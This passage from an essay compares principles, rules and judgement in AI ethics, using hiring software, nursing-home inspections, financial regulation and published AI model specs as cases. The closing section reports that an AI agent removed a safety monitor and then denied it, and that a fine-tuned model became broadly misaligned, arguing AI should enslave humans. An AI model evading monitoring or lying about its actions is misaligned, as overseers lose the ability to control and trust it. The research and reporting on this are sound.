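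Some uses of the word are still indefensible. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Kyle quotes, thought that anyone who calls it just to punish a person known to be innocent is pretending not to understand the word "just". Similarly, nobody could seriously call it fair to reject the best applicant because of her skin colour.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Computer Weekly that the common AI principles, including fairness, transparency, privacy and autonomy, are essentially contested. This seems too strong for transparency. If one person wants to be told that an employer uses AI and another wants the reasons for a rejection, they can settle most of their dispute by agreeing to call these by different names. They may still have a much narrower disagreement about how much disclosure is enough.

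People can also use the label to avoid defining a term. Karklina (2022) observes that this makes it tempting to apply the label to human dignity, and that doing so has serious implications for the claim that human rights are universal.

Gallie thought a good argument could have force even for people it fails to convert, and that each side should treat its rivals as a permanent source of criticism. By that standard, an employer that has chosen the merit view would still have to listen to a rejected applicant who holds the other view.

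### When transparency counts against an act

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, goes further than any of these philosophers. W.D. Ross, whose work inspired Beauchamp and Childress, had held that some features of an act, such as keeping a promise, always count in its favour, even when others outweigh them. Dancy thinks the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, gives the example of pleasure, which usually makes things better but makes them worse when someone takes it in another person's pain.

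Transparency can also count in favour of an act in some cases and against it in others. An employer tells an applicant that it rejected her because her medical treatment would stop her from starting in March. The decision may be wrong, but the employer's openness with her counts in its favour. If the employer publishes the same explanation on its website, the openness is what makes the publication wrong.

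A follower of Ross would say that openness still counts for something on the website but that privacy outweighs it. This seems strained, since it is hard to see anything even slightly good about telling strangers about her illness. A better reply is that the principle was too crude and should have been "give applicants the reasons for their own rejection". Furlan accepts that specification could in theory build in conditions like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* also sets out a more general argument against Dancy. Good judges can tell right from wrong from the ordinary facts of a case, and this would be inexplicable unless they had at least an implicit grasp of some regularities.

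That argument is strong, but particularists can make a useful point about governance without refuting it. A scheme that gave employers a point for each disclosure would reward the employer that published the applicant's illness on its website.

### Integrity and virtue in organisations

Managers have their own version of this debate. Business scholar Lynn Paine's *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (Harvard Business Review, 1994) contrasted two strategies. A compliance strategy aims to prevent lawbreaking, mainly through rules, monitoring and penalties. An integrity strategy also involves obeying the law, but it makes managers responsible for ethical behaviour and defines the values and habits of thought that should guide everyone's daily work. Paine wanted ethics to be a company's "governing ethos", not a constraint on it. Under either strategy, a recruiter who notices that the software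 rejects nearly all applicants from one town would ask whether this is legal. Under an integrity strategy, she is also expected to ask whether it is fair and to raise it if she thinks it isn't.

The two strategies can coexist. Molina, who studied the Cleveland Clinic, the Mayo Clinic and two US government health systems, recommended that organisations balance rules and sanctions with tools based on values.

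In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) applies a similar idea to the people who develop AI. He argues that principles have had little practical effect because they neglect motivation, and proposes four basic virtues: justice, honesty, responsibility and care. He adds two more, prudence and fortitude, to help people overcome the hidden psychological pressures that distort their decisions. For example, an engineer at a software vendor may know that the latest version marks women down but lack the courage to tell her boss the week before the launch, and another principle won't give her that courage. Hagendorff therefore also describes ways for organisations to cultivate these virtues.

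But virtues have the same difficulties as principles. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) notes that virtue ethics looks at a person's conduct as a whole, which makes it hard to apply to single situations, and that virtues can conflict. Care for a nervous applicant might call for a gentle rejection letter, and honesty for a blunt one. An applicant also can't see a recruiter's character, only what the recruiter did.

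### Whether anyone can check a judgement

The main weakness of this view is that judgement is hard to predict, check and contest. If fairness depends on a recruiter's judgement, an applicant cannot predict what will count against her, and two recruiters may reach opposite decisions about the same CV. An auditor can check whether a review took place within two weeks, but has no such test for whether it was wise. Applicants will also find it hard to contest a decision when the only explanation is that an experienced person considered everything, and that explanation can easily conceal prejudice. There is an obvious risk that open-ended norms will be applied less consistently than rules, though how much less is partly an empirical question.

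Defenders of judgement reply that it need not be private or arbitrary. Beauchamp argues in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms* that nobody in law or in ethics can escape judgement when obligations conflict, and that principles can discipline it without removing discretion.

The first is giving reasons. A recruiter who has to write "rejected because the job requires night shifts and she can only work days" makes a claim the applicant can dispute. If the job turns out to have no night shifts, the recruiter has to change either the reason or the decision.

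Precedent makes judgement more predictable. In *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, Beauchamp (2003) suggests that principles need supplements such as model cases of right action and an organisation's own experience. If the employer accepted one applicant's career gap because she had been caring for her father, the next carer can ask for the same treatment. But someone still has to decide whether two cases are alike in the ways that matter, and Furlan complains that Beauchamp never explains how.

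The remaining safeguard is review by others. *Moral powers and the moral community* (Cruft, 2023) describes the large role this has in Richardson's later work. Two people first work out together what a vague right requires of them. Others then accept their solution, and eventually the whole moral community ratifies it. A dyslexic applicant and an employer might agree that she can take the test in two sittings, other employers might copy this, and in time most people might think fairness requires it. The process is slow, and the result depends on who takes part. Annoni's worry about doctors applies equally to a panel of recruiters who review one another's rejections, so the panel would need some outsiders.

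People can review a system without completely understanding its software. In *AI and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley tentatively suggests that when a system's inner workings cannot be made transparent, the best alternative is to let people contest its outputs.

These safeguards make judgement much easier to defend, but they take time, and employers buy screening software to save time. If a system rejects 9,000 applicants a year and a recruiter needs ten minutes to reconsider each one, the reviews take 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year. Reviewing only those who object would take far less time, but then applicants would get a person's judgement only if they knew to ask for it.

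## The view that statements of value do not govern

Doctors can work with four vague principles, but they also answer to medical boards, can be sued for malpractice and can lose their licences. Sceptics think that these institutions govern doctors more than the principles do, and that AI ethics has copied the principles without the institutions. If an employer publishes the sentence "we select applicants fairly" and then selects them unfairly, the sentence itself carries no penalty.

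### What medicine has that AI development lacks

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) noted that the EU expert group's principles (respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) closely resemble those of medical ethics. He argued that medicine can rely on such principles because it has four things that AI development lacks.

One difference between medicine and AI development is that medicine has a common aim, backed by fiduciary duties, which are duties to put someone else's interests first. Doctors owe these duties to patients, whereas companies that develop AI owe them mainly to shareholders. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals also have to watch their budgets, but says strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' interests to do so. A job applicant has no such protection from the vendor of screening software, whose customer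 is the employer. The EU's AI Act gives vendors many obligations, but as of 2026 it doesn't require them to put the applicant's interests first.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and doctors and legislators have revised their standards after serious failures. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn how their decisions affected people. AI has had scandals since, but none has led to a detailed code that developers must follow to keep working. This difference also mostly holds, though seven years is a short time to build a profession.

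The third thing is proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases. In 2019 Mittelstadt found that developers had methods for discussing values during design, but that researchers had tried these mainly in universities and could not easily tell how far the finished product reflected the values. Developers now have many more methods, including IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC 42001 and HUDERIA, but there is still little evidence that any of them makes systems fairer.

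The last item on Mittelstadt's list is legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, while an engineer expelled from the IEEE can keep working. The legal half has changed more than anything else on the list. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that the AI Act applies directly to private companies without further national legislation. Authorities will be able to fine those that break it. But the fines fall on companies, and in most countries anyone can still build recruitment software without a licence. Mittelstadt had suggested licensing developers, starting with those who build high-risk systems.

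He also said that a principled approach "could be deemed successful" if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The EU now has the framework but not the fiduciary duties. So even on his account, principles may be a useful beginning, and he claims in his title only that they are not enough alone.

### Meaningless, isolated and toothless

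Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and calls AI principles useless. He makes three charges.

He calls them meaningless because people with opposite aims can endorse the same words. The oil and gas industry, for example, promotes its use of AI as sustainable. A company can also define "justice" to suit a product it has already designed, and then claim to have met that standard.

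Munn calls AI principles isolated because the industry that is supposed to apply them, and the education system that trains its workers, largely ignore ethics. He cites a review of 12 Australian university curricula that covered professional conduct but not larger questions about society and the planet. He also cites a survey of more than 200 experienced women in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances. The survey is damning evidence about the industry's culture but only indirect evidence about its AI principles, because a badly run company might still follow a specific rule if breaking it were expensive.

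His third charge is that the principles are toothless, since violating them carries no penalty. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles. The council had no power to veto a project, and Google dissolved it within two weeks.

Munn adds that principles are dangerous as well as useless, because they take money and expertise away from better work. He assumes, without offering measurements, that these resources are fixed and would otherwise go to something more effective. Philosophers who stopped drafting principles, for example, might not start auditing training data instead.

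Munn's alternatives also rely on some of the values in the statements he rejects. He wants companies to consult the groups that AI harms most, and to do more of the unglamorous work of documenting datasets and testing models. He describes the two aims of this technical work as transparency and accountability, enforced by lawsuits and fines. So he objects to relying on statements of these values, not to the values themselves.

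### Ethics washing

A more serious charge is that principles do harm by delaying legal regulation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, complains that ethics has become "the new 'industry self-regulation'". He describes a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

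Wagner also criticises governments. In 2018 the European Commission said it would base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asked why it did not simply enforce the Charter, since nobody can go to court over a guideline. Rességuier and Rodrigues likewise warn in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* (2020) that using ethics as a substitute for law invites misuse, especially by industry.

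The charge of ethics washing is that companies adopt principles in order to avoid regulation, and that these principles do delay regulation or let companies carry on as before. The first claim is about motive and the second is about effect, so they need different evidence.

Some good evidence about motive comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the EU's expert group and afterwards accused it of ethics washing (Green, 2021, *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*). After the group had spent months discussing "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow, its corporate members insisted that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document", according to an article in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022). This also counts against Munn's first charge, because the companies would hardly have fought over the wording if they had thought it meant nothing.

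But when Taylor and Dencik interviewed activists, scholars and people in industry for *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), they found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics.

The effect of guidelines on legislation is harder to establish. The EU proposed the AI Act in 2021, only two years after it published its ethics guidelines. If companies hoped that guidelines would prevent a European law, they were wrong. The guidelines may have delayed or weakened it, but nobody knows how quickly the EU would have acted without them.

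The effects of ethics work also don't always match the motives behind it. An employer might introduce an appeals process purely to impress a regulator, and rejected applicants would still be able to appeal. Another might hire a sincere ethicist and ignore all her recommendations. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, who wrote the article on the red lines, therefore considers it unhelpful to focus on intentions and looks instead at how much the people doing the ethics work are allowed to question. If a company lets its ethicist correct a facial recognition system's errors on Black faces but not ask whether the police should use it at all, the ethicist's good intentions make little difference. Bietti notes that IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the police killing of George Floyd, not because of its internal ethics process.

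Wagner offers six criteria that outsiders can apply without guessing at motives. A serious commitment should:

- involve everyone it affects, early and regularly;
- include independent outside oversight;
- explain how and why decisions were made;
- justify its choice of values and keep the list stable;
- not replace human rights;
- state how it relates to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

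An employer's one-line promise of fair selection fails nearly all of these criteria, whatever the employer meant by it. Whether better commitments change conduct is a separate question that requires experiments and audits.

### How OpenAI writes about ethics

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of its website. They also reviewed 180 research publications and kept 30 of the 31 that contained a word such as "ethics" or "ethical". They counted how often words for 75 concepts appeared each year, used software to group phrases with similar meanings, and read the most relevant documents.

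Only 16 of the 424 articles from OpenAI's website used any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text.

| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
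|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |

The word was more common in the research publications, at 17%. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI, and Wilfley and colleagues suggest that such collaborations encourage researchers to discuss ethics explicitly.

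The study of OpenAI's statements concludes that there was "significant ethics washing", but its evidence doesn't show this. OpenAI could hardly have used the language of ethics as cover when it barely used that language at all. Perhaps OpenAI now uses talk of safety that way instead. Showing this would require comparing what OpenAI said about safety with what it did. The study examined only what OpenAI said and leaves the comparison to future research.

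Word counts can also mislead. "Policy" was unusually common in 2017 and 2018 because in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, a policy is the system's strategy for choosing actions. An article about the risk of discrimination is about ethics even if it never uses the word "ethics".

The study gives sceptics one piece of evidence. By 2019 dozens of organisations had published ethics frameworks, yet a leading developer could still describe its responsibilities in a different vocabulary. Wilfley and colleagues argue that an emphasis on safety favours technical staff and compliance over the communities that AI affects. A screening system that never crashed or leaked data could be safe in the engineers' sense and still reject capable applicants for bad reasons.

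### In defence of guidelines and of ethics

Defenders of guidelines reply that Munn judges a young field by its worst examples. Some guidelines already set dozens of requirements. These don't have to specify a technical solution, as long as a non-expert can tell whether a company has met them. People also don't have to agree on what fairness is, because a guideline can require each company to choose a definition, test its system against it and publish the definition and the results.

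This is a good answer to the charge of meaninglessness, but it works better for some products than for others. A shopper who dislikes one app's definition of privacy can download another, but a job applicant does not choose the employer's software and cannot avoid it by learning how it defines fairness.

Defenders say that guidelines were never meant to enforce themselves. They compare guidelines to the CE mark, which manufacturers can put on many products after doing their own checks that the products meet EU requirements. But EU law requires the mark on those products, and authorities can take a product off the market if it doesn't comply, so the comparison supports the sceptics at least as much.

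Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, defends moral philosophy. By "ethics bashing" she means dismissing ethics altogether because companies have misused the word. Critics who say that governments need law or justice instead of ethics overlook that they are making moral arguments themselves. Deciding what the law should forbid requires moral judgment, as does calling ethics washing wrong.

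Bietti is right about this, but she doesn't defend corporate statements of value. She agrees with the sceptics that most in-house ethics work is a façade, and wants it done outside companies and without depending on their money. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that critics can use complaints about AI to hide their own responsibility for the values it embodies.

### From soft law to statute

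The remaining reply is that soft law often comes before binding law, so principles that don't govern now can still govern later. The OECD's 2019 text and the EU's 2024 AI Act offer a way to test this.

The AI Act's clearest borrowing from the OECD is its definition of an AI system, which determines only which systems the law covers. The OECD's 2023 update allowed for implicit objectives and for systems that adapt to varying degrees after deployment, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains. The AI Act likewise refers to a machine-based system with varying levels of autonomy that may adapt, according to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025). The Commission's 2021 proposal had instead relied on a list of programming techniques, so the lawmakers moved towards the OECD's wording.

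Transparency is a better test because it is one of the five values. The AI Act contains recognisable versions of the OECD's requests to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to give them the information they need to challenge an outcome.

Under the Act, an employer that uses a high-risk system to help decide whom to hire must tell applicants that it does so. An applicant significantly affected by the decision can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act is narrower than the OECD's principle because these duties cover only high-risk systems and the right to an explanation does not include a right to have the decision changed. But the Act specifies who must give the explanation, which the OECD's principle does not.

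It is much less certain that the OECD's principle caused any of this. The EU had already adopted a data protection law in 2016 that entitles people to contest fully automated decisions and to receive information about the logic behind them, so binding law came before the soft law as well as after it. The AI Act's preamble cites the expert group's 2019 guidelines, so ethics documents had some part in the drafting, though older law probably did too.

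Sceptics can also point out that the OECD asked for this openness in May 2019, but that, after the postponement, employers will not have to tell applicants about their screening software until December 2027.

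## Whether acting on values differs from following rules and controls

An employer can comply with a duty to tell applicants about its screening software and still leave most of them uninformed. Suppose a country requires every employer that screens applications with AI to send each applicant a written notice. A large retailer sends 900 words of legal prose that mention "automated processing operations" in the seventh paragraph, and hardly any applicants realise that software will score them. A bakery with twelve applicants invites them all in, shows them the software and answers questions for an hour, but never sends a notice. The retailer has complied with the law and the bakery has broken it, although the bakery did far more for transparency.

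### Why rules and their purposes come apart

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that any rule can go wrong like this because it relies on a generalisation. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs to spare its customers annoyance, since dogs often annoy people. The ban is over-inclusive because it covers an old dog that would sleep under the table, and under-inclusive because it doesn't cover a screaming child. DeCew, who reviewed Schauer's book, gives the example of a drinking age of 21, which is under-inclusive because some people over 21 can't drink responsibly. The duty to send a notice is over-inclusive in the bakery's case and under-inclusive in the retailer's.

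DeCew explains that Schauer did not think this made a rule defective. In his view, people often treat the generalisation as entrenched, letting it decide a case even when they can see that it doesn't serve its purpose there. A waiter who lets in every dog that looks quiet is acting on the purpose, and the restaurant has only a rule of thumb. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* uses the term "serious rule" for one that dictates what to do in every case within its terms. It argues that rules work best when people believe they are serious, even though that belief is not quite true.

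Someone who follows a rule asks whether its terms cover the case, while someone who acts on a value asks what would serve that value in the case. The answers usually agree, since the rule would have little point if they didn't. The difference requires only that generalisations have exceptions, so recognising it doesn't require accepting Dancy's particularism.

If an inspector lets the bakery off, the retailer can claim that its store managers also explained the software in person, and the inspector then has to find out whether they did. Some inspectors will be lazy or will favor the bakery. A serious rule doesn't let inspectors decide whom to excuse, although it leads to some silly fines, perhaps including the bakery's.

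The legislature could amend the rule to require "plain language", but somebody would have to judge what counts as plain, so the rule would contain an open-ended norm. It could instead cap the notice at 150 words and set a maximum reading age. Both limits are easy to check, but the retailer could meet them with 150 short words that reveal nothing. Controls have the same weakness. If each business had to log every notice, the retailer would have a complete log and the bakery an empty one, and an auditor who certifies management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 might never ask an applicant what she understood.

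### What rules and open-ended norms cost

Lawyers call open-ended norms "standards". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares them with rules in economic terms and argues that the main difference is timing. The legislature decides what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or inspector decides what an open-ended norm requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to study the likely cases in advance. An open-ended norm takes more work to apply because employers, and any official who later judges them, have to determine what it requires.

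Suppose a regulator wants employers to treat career gaps fairly. Working out a good rule costs £100,000, and using it costs £5 per job application. Adopting the norm "treat career gaps fairly" costs £10,000, but using it costs £50 per application because a recruiter has to think about each one. At 2,000 applications, both cost £110,000, and beyond that the rule is cheaper.

Rules also become more expensive as cases become more varied. With 20,000 applications, the rule costs £200,000 and the norm £1.01 million. But if there are fifty kinds of career gap and each needs its own £100,000 of research, the rules cost £5.1 million, while the norm still costs £1.01 million. This helps to explain why traffic law has a numerical speed limit but only a general duty to drive with care. Drivers choose a speed all the time, but careless driving takes too many forms for each to have its own rule.

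Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with a rule than with a standard, because they can find out more cheaply what a rule requires. An employer that would have to pay a lawyer to interpret a standard such as "fairly" may guess instead.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates two things people often confuse: when a norm's content is decided and how finely the norm distinguishes between kinds of behaviour. A legislature could write an elaborate rule with an exception for employers that explain their software in person. An inspector could apply a vague norm crudely, for example by treating every missing notice as unfair. Comparing the crudest rule with the wisest judge is therefore misleading. Writing exceptions into rules makes Schauer's problem smaller in practice, though even a long list will eventually miss a case.

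Precedent also narrows the difference between acting on values and following rules. Once a court has held that 900 words of legal prose do not inform anyone, the next employer has something close to a rule to follow.

### Nursing-home inspectors in Australia and the United States

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) found that inspectors do not always apply precise rules more consistently than vague norms.

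In 1987 Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad norms, such as respect for residents' dignity and a "homelike environment". The United States had more than 500 federal requirements in 1986, and with state requirements most American inspectors were checking over a thousand. Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected the Australian norms to be unreliable and were embarrassed by them when they spoke to American regulators.

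To test the norms, an experienced nurse inspected each of about 50 Australian homes during the official team's visit. The nurse and the team separately rated every norm as met, action required or urgent action required, and compared ratings only afterwards. They agreed about the homelike environment in 88% of homes before discussion and in 94% after. For the total score across all 31 norms, the reliability coefficient, which is 1 when ratings are perfectly consistent, was 0.93 before discussion.

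American studies had found much less agreement.

| Where | Who inspected | How far they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | A state team, then a federal team about a month later | On 8% of 437 deficiencies |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | Two state teams, a day apart | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | A state team and an independent team at the same time | On 58% of deficiencies |

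These figures exaggerate the contrast. The American percentages count only the problems that inspectors found, while the Australian ones also count the cases where both sides found nothing wrong. Suppose two teams check the same 500 requirements, each finds 20 breaches, and five of the breaches are found by both. The teams agree on five of the 35 breaches they found between them, or 14%, but on 470 of the 500 requirements, or 94%.

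The Australian result is still impressive. On 12 of the 31 norms, fewer than half the homes had passed, and the nurse and the team agreed about failures as often as about passes. The timing of the visits can't explain everything either, because the second team in Tennessee found twice as many deficiencies as the first, even though a home that had just failed an inspection would be expected to fix problems.

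Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. No American inspector could remember a thousand requirements, so inspectors forgot some and used others out of habit. They first decided that something was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite. Depending on how hard they looked, they could cite the same problem once, three times or not at all. The detailed rules had therefore given them more discretion. An Australian team could discuss the evidence on each of its 31 norms and had to explain its ratings to the home's managers.

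The detailed rules also made it easier for homes to appear compliant. If inspectors counted attendance at activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents. One American administrator described how a home could achieve "paper compliance without real compliance". Following a rule could also cause residents distress. A Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which the regulations forbade. He ignored the breach because neither resident was able to use the toilet and moving either of them would have caused distress, but he warned that a colleague might not ignore it.

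The Australian inspectors avoided some arguments by asking residents for their views. Two inspectors who may never agree on what good food is can still agree on whether the residents of a home like what they eat. An auditor of a hiring system could ask applicants whether they had understood a notice. Asking applicants is less useful for judging fairness, because an applicant cannot tell from her own experience whether the software favours people like her.

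The study is limited because only two people did the independent ratings, and the researchers suspected that inspectors from different Australian states would have agreed less. The norms also had a lot of support, since government, industry, unions and residents' groups had negotiated them together and 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on them. Inspectors working from the 31 sentences alone might have done much worse.

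Consistent ratings also do not guarantee good care. Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, reported that 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by Bupa had failed health and safety standards. Australia had replaced the 1987 system by then, so the scandal is weak evidence about the 31 norms themselves, but they had evidently not fixed the industry permanently.

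### Ethics programmes inside companies

Unlike inspectors, who apply norms to other people, employees have to apply them to their own work, often when nobody is watching. Companies have tried both of Paine's strategies, compliance and integrity, to influence what employees do.

Since 1991, US federal sentencing guidelines have offered lighter penalties to convicted companies that had tried to prevent and detect crime. This gives companies a financial reason to set up ethics and compliance programmes, even if they don't expect the programmes to improve anyone's behaviour.

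In *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, Treviño and colleagues (1999) surveyed employees at six large American companies about what made ethics and compliance programmes work. An approach based on shared values worked best. Programmes also worked better when leaders cared about ethics and when the company treated its staff fairly and rewarded ethical conduct. The most harmful factors were a culture of unquestioning obedience and employees' belief that the programme existed only to protect top managers from blame.

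In *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, a companion study of one large financial services company, Weaver and Treviño (1999) found that seeing the ethics programme as affirming values was associated with seven outcomes in employees' attitudes and behaviour. Seeing it as oriented towards compliance was associated with four, so compliance was also of some use. Employees could see both orientations in the same programme.

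Both studies relied on what employees said at one point in time. People who like their employer may describe its programme as principled and also report that their colleagues behave well, even if the programme had no effect on that behaviour. Well-run companies may also be more likely to talk about values. So neither study can show that a badly run company would improve by replacing its rulebook with a statement of values.

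Killingsworth (2012), in *Modeling the Message*, draws on behavioural science to argue that managers send employees unmistakable messages about compliance through their conduct. This is plausible and fits the survey. If the head of recruitment praises whoever fills posts fastest, recruiters will conclude that reviewing rejections carefully is a waste of time, whatever the company's ethics programme recommends.

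### Financial regulation before and after 2008

Britain's financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had eleven principles for businesses, one of which required firms to treat customers fairly. In 2007 the FSA announced that it would rely more on these principles and less on detailed rules, so that firms would think about results instead of ticking boxes.

In September 2007, depositors queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on short-term borrowing. It was the first run on a British bank for more than a century. The global crisis followed a year later. In 2009 Hector Sants, chief executive of the Financial Services Authority, conceded that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles".

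The crisis is weaker evidence against broad norms than the line suggests. The FSA's own review of Northern Rock found that supervisors had not engaged closely enough with the bank and that managers had not checked the supervisors' work. Inspectors who rarely visit a bank will miss breaches of detailed rules too. The FSA also still had thousands of pages of rules, and those on how much capital banks must hold were among the most detailed.

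Detailed rules did not protect the United States either. Before it collapsed, the investment bank Lehman Brothers relied on an accounting rule to record some short-term loans as sales, by handing over securities worth at least 5% more than the cash it received. This temporarily removed up to $50 billion from its balance sheet just before it reported its results. Like the retailer with its notice, Lehman used the terms of a rule against its purpose.

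A dispute over insurance gives better evidence for broad norms. British banks sold millions of policies meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower lost her job or fell ill. They sold some to self-employed people who could never have claimed. When the FSA told banks to compensate customers, the banks argued in court that the regulator could not use a general principle to demand more than its detailed selling rules did. They lost in 2011 and eventually paid out more than £38 billion. The duty to treat customers fairly covered conduct that the specific rules missed, but it didn't stop the banks from selling the policies for years, and customers waited a long time for their money.

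In Britain, the FSA's successor kept the principles instead of going back to relying on rules alone. In 2023 it added a duty to "act to deliver good outcomes" for retail customers, supported by more specific rules and long guidance.

### How developers guide AI models

AI companies must decide how much to rely on rules to guide their models' behaviour. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world now publish documents on how they intend their models to behave, but have little independent guidance on writing them.

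Anthropic published a new one in January 2026 for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe a trade-off that Schauer would have recognised. Clear rules make a model more predictable, its violations easier to spot and the model itself harder to manipulate. But rules don't anticipate every situation, and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their goal. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement and good values, and tries to explain the rules it does impose. It thinks rules make most sense when:

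- errors would be so costly that predictability becomes critical;
- the model's judgement may not be robust enough;
- the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

It therefore keeps a few "hard constraints", which Claude should never violate, even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires it to.

The first of Anthropic's two main reasons for this approach is that Claude is highly capable, so Anthropic wants to treat it like an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist. The comparison is limited because senior doctors have earned trust over years and can lose their licences. One model also makes decisions for millions of people, so a single flaw in its judgement can affect many of them at once. For now, Anthropic partly addresses this risk by prioritising human oversight over Claude's broader ethical judgement.

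The second reason is Anthropic's belief that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour can change its wider character. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. If an applicant told an employer's chatbot that her father had died and asked to move her interview, a chatbot following this rule would send her to a counsellor when she needed a new date. Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow the rule even when it doesn't help might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to.

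Some experimental evidence suggests that models generalise from the apparent reason for an action as well as from the action itself. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. When the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, training on the same code produced almost none of this wider misbehaviour. The experiment did not compare an explained rule with the same rule unexplained, so it supports only part of Anthropic's argument.

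In 2023 Anthropic researchers compared general and specific principles and found that their largest models could learn to be broadly harmless from one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". More detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms. Those models were far weaker than today's, but the result fits the evidence from nursing homes and banks fairly well.

OpenAI puts more weight on explicit rules. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a small set of hard rules that nobody using the model can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. It says that publishing these in writing helps people tell whether odd behaviour is a mistake or intended, and gives OpenAI's staff a shared reference and evaluators something to test against. It adds that rules help when a model knows too little about the user's situation to judge well.

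OpenAI adds that more intelligent models would still need the rules. People disagree about what "helpful and safe" means, and if that were a model's only instruction, they would have no text to argue over and the model would make all the decisions. OpenAI considers "be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure", because a model also needs guidance on, for instance, what to do when honesty conflicts with warmth. OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people to read, while Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, which probably explains some of the difference between the two documents.

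In October 2026 OpenAI moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's approach. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises OpenAI's guidance around five values. OpenAI says models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Most of the rules are still defaults within firm limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The five values are being faithful to what people intend, avoiding harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency and acting with care; they do not include fairness or accountability.

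Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the change is smaller than it looks. He considers the five values to still be rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Such teaching matters because examples guide a model's decisions roughly as precedents guide a court's.

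The new Model Spec also limits how far a model may act on its own judgement. OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, but also against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should raise what the user may have overlooked and then let the user decide. Suppose an employer tells a model to reject everyone with a career gap of more than a year. The model could point out that this will exclude many parents, but the employer would normally decide unless the instruction crosses a firm limit, such as the one on breaking the law. Following the instruction would be faithful to the employer's intent but might still be unfair to the applicants.

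Anthropic's approach makes it harder for outsiders to check Claude's behavior, because a departure from a broad principle is harder to identify than a departure from a rule. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany thinks Anthropic's definitions, examples and ranked priorities make many of the broad principles more concrete, and that the constitution contributes to transparency, though it could have done more.

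Neither company claims that its models always behave as intended. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec, and is testing new ways to teach them the values. Constantin reports that a week before publishing the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A better balance between rules and values would not have helped much, since the agent violated both.

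### When the difference matters

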